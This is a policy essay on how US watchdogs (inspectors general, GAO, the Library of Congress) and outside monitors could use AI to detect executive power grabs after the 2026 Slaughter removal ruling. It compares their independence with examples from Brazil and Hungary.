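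The Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single president. He argued that officials who use that power act for the president, so voters can hold the president responsible for them only if the president can remove them. The 1935 court had seen the FTC as mainly an assistant to Congress and the courts. Roberts replied that it issues binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies, and that all of this is executive work.

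Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not specifically address removal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. The court upheld removal protections for the Reserve's governors the same day in *Trump v. Cook* because of the Reserve's distinct history, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

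Whether a warning office can have a protected director depends largely on whether reading records and reporting on them counts as executive power, a term the court did not define. Roberts quoted an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. He wrote that Congress may "establish independent agencies to assist it with its functions" but may not impose them on the president. An AI unit that only reads and reports could therefore probably have a protected director if it belonged to Congress, but probably not if it belonged to a government department.

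The law had never let inspectors general keep their jobs against a president's wishes, so they lost little directly, but Congress lost the obvious way to strengthen them. The 30-day notice rule could also be in danger if courts come to treat the wait as a limit on removal.

The unit's ordinary analysts might be exposed to dismissal too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and included no exception for civil servants, though other precedents still protect them. Caputo notes that a February 2026 regulation lets the government dismiss some career officials at will. An analyst who writes about presidential power might well be among them. In June a federal appeals court agreed to have all its judges consider whether the attorney general can dismiss immigration judges without restriction, according to Bloomberg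 Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead control agencies through procedure, for example by requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act. Such a rule may restrain a regulator, but it also makes it easier to stop a watchdog from acting by dismissing its members. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the board that reviews how surveillance programmes affect privacy. That left one member, too few to take formal decisions.

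### An AI unit inside the executive

An internal unit would still be useful against plots that start below the president, such as a police commander building up a private force, because the president would want to know about them.

An AI system could also connect complaints that different offices receive. Suppose an employee at Homeland Security reports an unexplained lease on an empty warehouse, someone at the Justice Department reports a list of local journalists, and an officer at the Pentagon reports an exercise with no paperwork. Three inspectors general would each open a minor file. A system with access to all three might detect that they name the same contractor. But it would also contain a list of people willing to report their superiors, which could pass to a new inspector general loyal to the executive. The office that took each complaint should therefore keep the name, and the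 shared system should hold only a number in its place.

When an inspector general finds an especially serious problem, the law requires them to report it to the head of the department, who has seven days to pass the report to Congress. If the warning concerns the president, someone the president chose can therefore read it up to a week before Congress can act on it. The rule should be changed so that the unit reports to the department head and Congress at the same time.

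An inspector general's AI analysis unit should plan for losing all its access in a single morning. After the January 2025 emails dismissing inspectors general, agency heads cut them off from their devices, networks and buildings. As a simple precaution, the unit could send a short report every Friday to the senior member of each party on one committee, even when it has found nothing. If no report arrives, the committee can start asking questions on Monday. The executive might claim that the reports were privileged, so they should contain counts and file numbers rather than documents.

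None of this would protect the unit's investigation of a president for long if that president were determined to stop it. The unit's closure might be the most valuable warning it could give, and Congress would need someone else ready to continue the work.

### The Government Accountability Office

GAO, which has audited the executive for Congress since 1921, is the obvious candidate. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. It has about 3,500 staff and a budget of about $812 million, which the House's 2027 spending bill would cut by $200 million, or about a quarter. In May 2025 GAO turned away a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, on the grounds that GAO is part of the legislative branch, an argument unavailable to inspectors general because they work inside the executive branch.

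The law requires agencies to give GAO the records it needs. If an agency refuses, GAO makes a formal request, waits 20 days, reports the refusal to Congress and the president, and can sue after another 20 days, so reaching court takes about six weeks. GAO cannot sue at all for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. The president or the budget director can also block a suit over some internal advice and law enforcement files by certifying that disclosure would seriously harm the government's work. Someone planning a self-coup would keep the important papers in these protected categories.

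GAO already studies the government's AI. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI systems that covers their governance, data, performance and monitoring. In July 2025 it reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. It also has an innovation lab that tests AI for its own auditors. Forethought wants Congress to give GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security, where few outsiders can look. Expanding GAO seems a better use of new money than creating a separate audit body, since GAO already has staff with security clearances and a century of experience obtaining documents from reluctant officials.

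### Withheld funds

GAO's main dispute with the administration is about money that Congress approved and the executive did not spend. It has found repeated violations of the 1974 law on withholding funds, and the White House budget office (OMB) rejects those findings. The Supreme Court suggested in 2025 that only GAO may be able to sue over such violations (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). Lawmakers from both parties have urged GAO to sue, but it had not done so by mid-November 2026.

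GAO has used this power once, in 1975, and dropped the case after President Gerald Ford's administration released the money. Its caution is understandable, because losing in court could permanently end the threat of a lawsuit. But the threat also weakens if GAO never sues, because a president can plan on it not suing.

AI could help here without having to infer the president's intentions. In August 2025 the administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress's time to consider the request ran out. A system that compared each programme's spending with earlier years could have flagged any unusually slow spending by June. If a $1.2 billion programme has normally committed 60 percent of its money by the end of May but has committed only 15 percent this year, the $540 million gap needs an explanation. Some gaps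 would be ordinary delays, but GAO could ask about the twenty largest while there was still time to spend the money.

GAO's experience is also a fair test of whether early warning changes anything. Its findings have been public and specific, and Congress has had plenty of notice. A faster system would have produced the same findings a few months sooner, and the same acting head would still have decided whether to sue.

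### Who leads GAO

Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended on 29 December 2025, during what Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) called a clash with the White House. He had named Orice Williams Brown, the chief operating officer, to take over. GAO's *Comptroller General* says she holds all the powers of the post until the Senate confirms a successor. The law that usually lets presidents fill vacancies temporarily does not apply to GAO, so Trump could not choose the acting head.

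The president nominates the head of the GAO, and on 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the OMB official who had suggested using AI to keep agencies in line with "presidential direction". According to *The changing of GAO's guard*, by the ethics watchdog CREW, the law requires a commission of congressional leaders to recommend at least three candidates, and every earlier president under this procedure picked from its list. In *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*, Heckman (2026) reports that a Senate aide said Ueland's nomination bypassed that process.

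Eric Ueland, the nominee to head GAO, promised at his hearing to oversee the administration he had helped to run. "I'm not here as a plant," he said (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). He spent many years as a Senate aide and knows the budget well, and, coming from OMB, he would know where the unspent money is. But he would be judging decisions made by recent colleagues. *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) argues that his confirmation would endanger GAO's independence for his entire 15-year term.

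A Senate committee had advanced Trump's nominee to run the GAO by 1 December. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping the nomination out of a vote on a group of nominees (Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). Republicans would therefore have to vote on it separately before they give up control of the Senate in January. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has promised a "bipartisan process" under the new majority (Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

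Only Congress can remove a comptroller general, through impeachment or a joint resolution that gives a cause. The president can veto the resolution. This protection is valuable while the comptroller general is independent, but it would also make a partisan hard to remove. A partisan confirmed this month would stay until late 2041, after four more presidential elections. The end of each term is also known years in advance, so a president knows when to prepare a candidate.

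### The Librarian of Congress

A legislative agency can be vulnerable even before its head's term ends. On 8 May 2025 Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, by email. The White House objected to her diversity policies and to children's books it considered unsuitable. Trump named the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, as acting librarian. The Library's staff did not accept Blanche, and Hayden's deputy, Robert Newlen, took charge instead.

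Two days after Hayden's dismissal, the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Copyright Office inside the Library. Her office had just published a report that questioned some AI companies' use of copyrighted work. She sued, and a district judge refused to keep her in office. In September 2025 an appeals court let her return while the case continued, reasoning that Trump probably had no power to appoint Blanche. In January 2026 the Supreme Court postponed ruling on the government's request to remove her until it had decided *Slaughter*. That decision expressly leaves open what happens to officials in other posts.

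The government has a serious argument for presidential control of the Library of Congress, since the president appoints the librarian and the Library's Copyright Office makes rules that bind the public, which looks like executive work. But the Library also contains the Congressional Research Service, whose director the librarian appoints. A president who controlled the Library could learn what legislators were asking the service in confidence. An AI warning unit in the service would therefore be less secure than it looks, even though the service exercises nothing like executive power.

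| Post | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who fills a sudden vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of a department | President, with the Senate's consent | President | President, from inspectors general's staff |
| Librarian of Congress | President, with the Senate's consent | The law is silent; Trump dismissed one in 2025 | In dispute |
| Comptroller general | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress | An official whom the outgoing head chose |
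| Director of the Congressional Budget Office | Leaders of both chambers | Either chamber | Leaders of both chambers |

Of the four arrangements, the Congressional Budget Office's is the safest against a president, who has no part in it, but the weakest against a hostile majority in Congress. A new AI unit could copy the Budget Office's appointment process and adopt GAO's rule that the outgoing head names an acting head. The unit should also not make rules or issue licenses, so that courts have no reason to call its work executive.

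### Finding fraud and finding a power grab

Public auditors have more experience with AI than most overseers. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the government for Congress and is not part of the judiciary, uses a system called Alice. Every day, Alice checks new federal tenders and contracts for signs of irregularity and sends alerts to auditors. They review the alerts and can have a doubtful tender corrected or suspended before anybody signs a contract. Another of the court's tools, Adele, looks for signs of collusion between bidders, such as bids from the same internet address.

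The economists Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model on the budgets of Brazilian municipalities and the results of past audits, which the federal comptroller had assigned by lottery. They found that auditors who used the model's predictions to choose where to audit could catch almost twice as many corrupt municipalities with the same number of audits.

American inspectors general have had similar success with simpler methods. In January 2023 their pandemic committee reported that it had searched 33 million applications for relief loans and grants and found 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers linked to $5.4 billion in payments. The search mainly compared databases, and some of the numbers may have had innocent explanations. Still, no team of people could have checked so many applications by hand.

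The same results are unlikely against a self-coup. The Brazilian model was trained on many audited towns, a large share of them corrupt, while established democracies have had only a handful of self-coups. Fraud also leaves contradictions in the records that can be found without knowing the motive, such as a loan application from a dead person. But when a president replaces a police chief to prepare for a self-coup, the records may be accurate and the act lawful, and only the purpose is wrong.

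A power grab also has to be detected sooner than fraud. An auditor who finds a false invoice a year late can often recover some of the money, but a report that comes a year after a coup is too late to stop it. A minister usually has some interest in catching thieves in the department, so auditors get at least grudging help, but people planning a power grab would give them none.

Audit tools are still useful when a power grab requires spending on things like detention space, riot equipment, surveillance software or bonuses for a favoured police unit. An auditor could ask an AI system to flag any sudden spending of this kind that does not match the agency's published plans. The system would also flag preparations for a hurricane or a large sporting event, so auditors should respond to each alert by questioning the agency, not accusing it.

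### Hungary's State Audit Office

Hungary shows what can happen when a ruling party controls the auditor. Its parliament elects the president of the State Audit Office for 12 years by a two-thirds vote, which ought to require agreement between parties. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats. That summer parliament chose László Domokos, a Fidesz member of parliament, to run the office, and he stayed until 2022.

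In December 2017, four months before an election, the office found that Jobbik, then the largest opposition party, had rented billboards at an unfairly low price. It treated the discount as an illegal donation, told the party to repay about 330 million forints and cut its state funding by the same amount, a total of about $2.5 million. It penalised several smaller opposition parties soon afterwards, but not Fidesz. The parties could not appeal to a court. Jobbik may have broken the rules, since the billboards belonged to a businessman who had fallen out with Orbán. But even accurate findings can distort an election if the auditor scrutinises only one side.

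The office was not completely captured. In March 2025, under a different president, it reported serious problems with public money that the central bank had put into a foundation. The bank's long-serving governor, once a close ally of Orbán, was leaving his post at the time. A captured watchdog can still report accurately on people the ruling party no longer protects, and those findings may make it look more independent than it is.

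AI would make selective auditing easier. An auditor loyal to the governing party could have a system check every receipt from eight opposition parties in a weekend and never run it on the governing party. An easy remedy would be a law requiring the office to run the same checks on every party's accounts on the same day, and to publish the rules and the number of alerts for each party. An outside group could then repeat the checks on the published accounts. An auditor could still choose rules that hurt one side, but others could see the choice.

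### Monitors outside the state

A president cannot wait for the head of a private group to finish a term and then appoint a successor. Forethought proposes an organisation that would use public sources to monitor how the government uses AI. It would build an automated tracker of executive orders, agency directives, emergency declarations, AI purchases and decisions to reclassify documents. It would also send regular freedom of information requests for purchase records and usage logs, and publish the important findings. Longview Philanthropy included this kind of monitoring in its funding call.

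The work looks feasible. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, publishes roughly 100 documents each working day. A current model could read and sort them in minutes, and people would then check the few that seemed important. Four analysts and a lawyer at $180,000 each, with $100,000 for AI models, would cost $1 million a year.

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which began in 2017 with law students at Stanford and Yale, already numbers each government action and links it to later changes and lawsuits. Entry 1539, for example, covers the dismissal of the health department's inspector general. An AI tracker could copy this format, which lets readers trace each entry to a document and see whether a court has since reversed the action.

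Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, runs OpenOMB, a searchable copy of the documents in which OMB releases money to agencies. The law requires OMB to post each one within two business days. In March 2025 OMB took the collection offline, saying that it contained sensitive information. Protect Democracy and CREW sued and won, and the documents came back online in August. A tracker would have had no new documents for almost five months, but it could have reported the gap on the third day. An AI system could keep a list of every publication the law requires and raise an alert when one fails to appear.

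Public sources can sometimes reveal a lot about secret programmes. The Federation of American Scientists uses them to track the world's nuclear arsenals, and Forethought describes the federation's tracker as the gold standard. When the US government disclosed in 2010 that it had 5,113 warheads, the federation had already estimated about 5,100. But warheads involve factories, bases and treaties, and their number changes slowly, whereas an instruction to an AI model leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph.

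Trackers of democratic decline are harder to check. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks several hundred colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 the following February, but there is no official figure to compare it with. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that such ratings may partly reflect experts' growing pessimism, because more objective measures, such as how often leaders lose elections, show little decline worldwide. Others reply that modern leaders weaken democracy in ways those measures miss. A monitor could avoid some of this argument by scoring small, checkable forecasts as well as giving an overall grade.

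Private monitors are vulnerable because they depend on funders. Freedom House, which rates political freedom in almost every country, long relied on US government grants for most of its income and had to lay off staff when the administration cut foreign aid in 2025. Private donations avoid that problem, but donors may have political aims. The executive can also put pressure on a group it dislikes. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that criticises conservative media. A federal judge blocked the demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting, but the group still had to pay lawyers. Since *Slaughter*, the president can also remove any FTC commissioner who objects to such a demand.

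Forethought expects outside monitoring to be hardest in classified areas, which may be the ones that matter most, and worries that it might not make much difference. An outside group also cannot compel witnesses to testify. It can request records, but agencies often take months to respond, although the law gives them 20 working days, and thousands of AI-written requests would add to the backlog.

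### Dividing the work

| Place | What it can see | Who can stop it | What it can do with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the executive | Internal records and staff complaints | The president, within a day | Tell the department's head and Congress |
| Under the legislature | Public records and whatever agencies hand over | A hostile majority or a partisan head | Publish, testify and sometimes sue |
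| Outside the state | Public records and leaks | Donors, or officials who investigate it | Publish and sue for records |

The main AI unit should probably sit under the legislature. It would have less access than an inspector general, but it would survive publishing an unwelcome report, and it could ask a committee to issue a subpoena. A small team could start inside GAO, which has the staff and the legal right to records. If Ueland or another close ally of a president takes over GAO, a separate office with the Congressional Budget Office's appointment rules would be safer, although it would need its own law to get the same records.

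Inspectors general and outside trackers could supply information that the legislature's analysis unit lacks. Suppose a tracker notices that the documents releasing money for an election security programme have stopped appearing. The legislature's unit checks the spending figures, finds that the programme has committed almost nothing since March, and asks the agency why. An inspector general's staff can then look for the instruction that stopped the payments. If the president has dismissed that inspector general, the unit has lost a source, but the tracker's report and the spending figures are already public.

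This arrangement works only if inspectors general, public auditors and independent monitors use separate databases and AI models. A common system would be cheaper and would find connections faster, but an inspector general loyal to the executive could use it to read the other two bodies' suspicions. The three should share their finished findings but not their questions.
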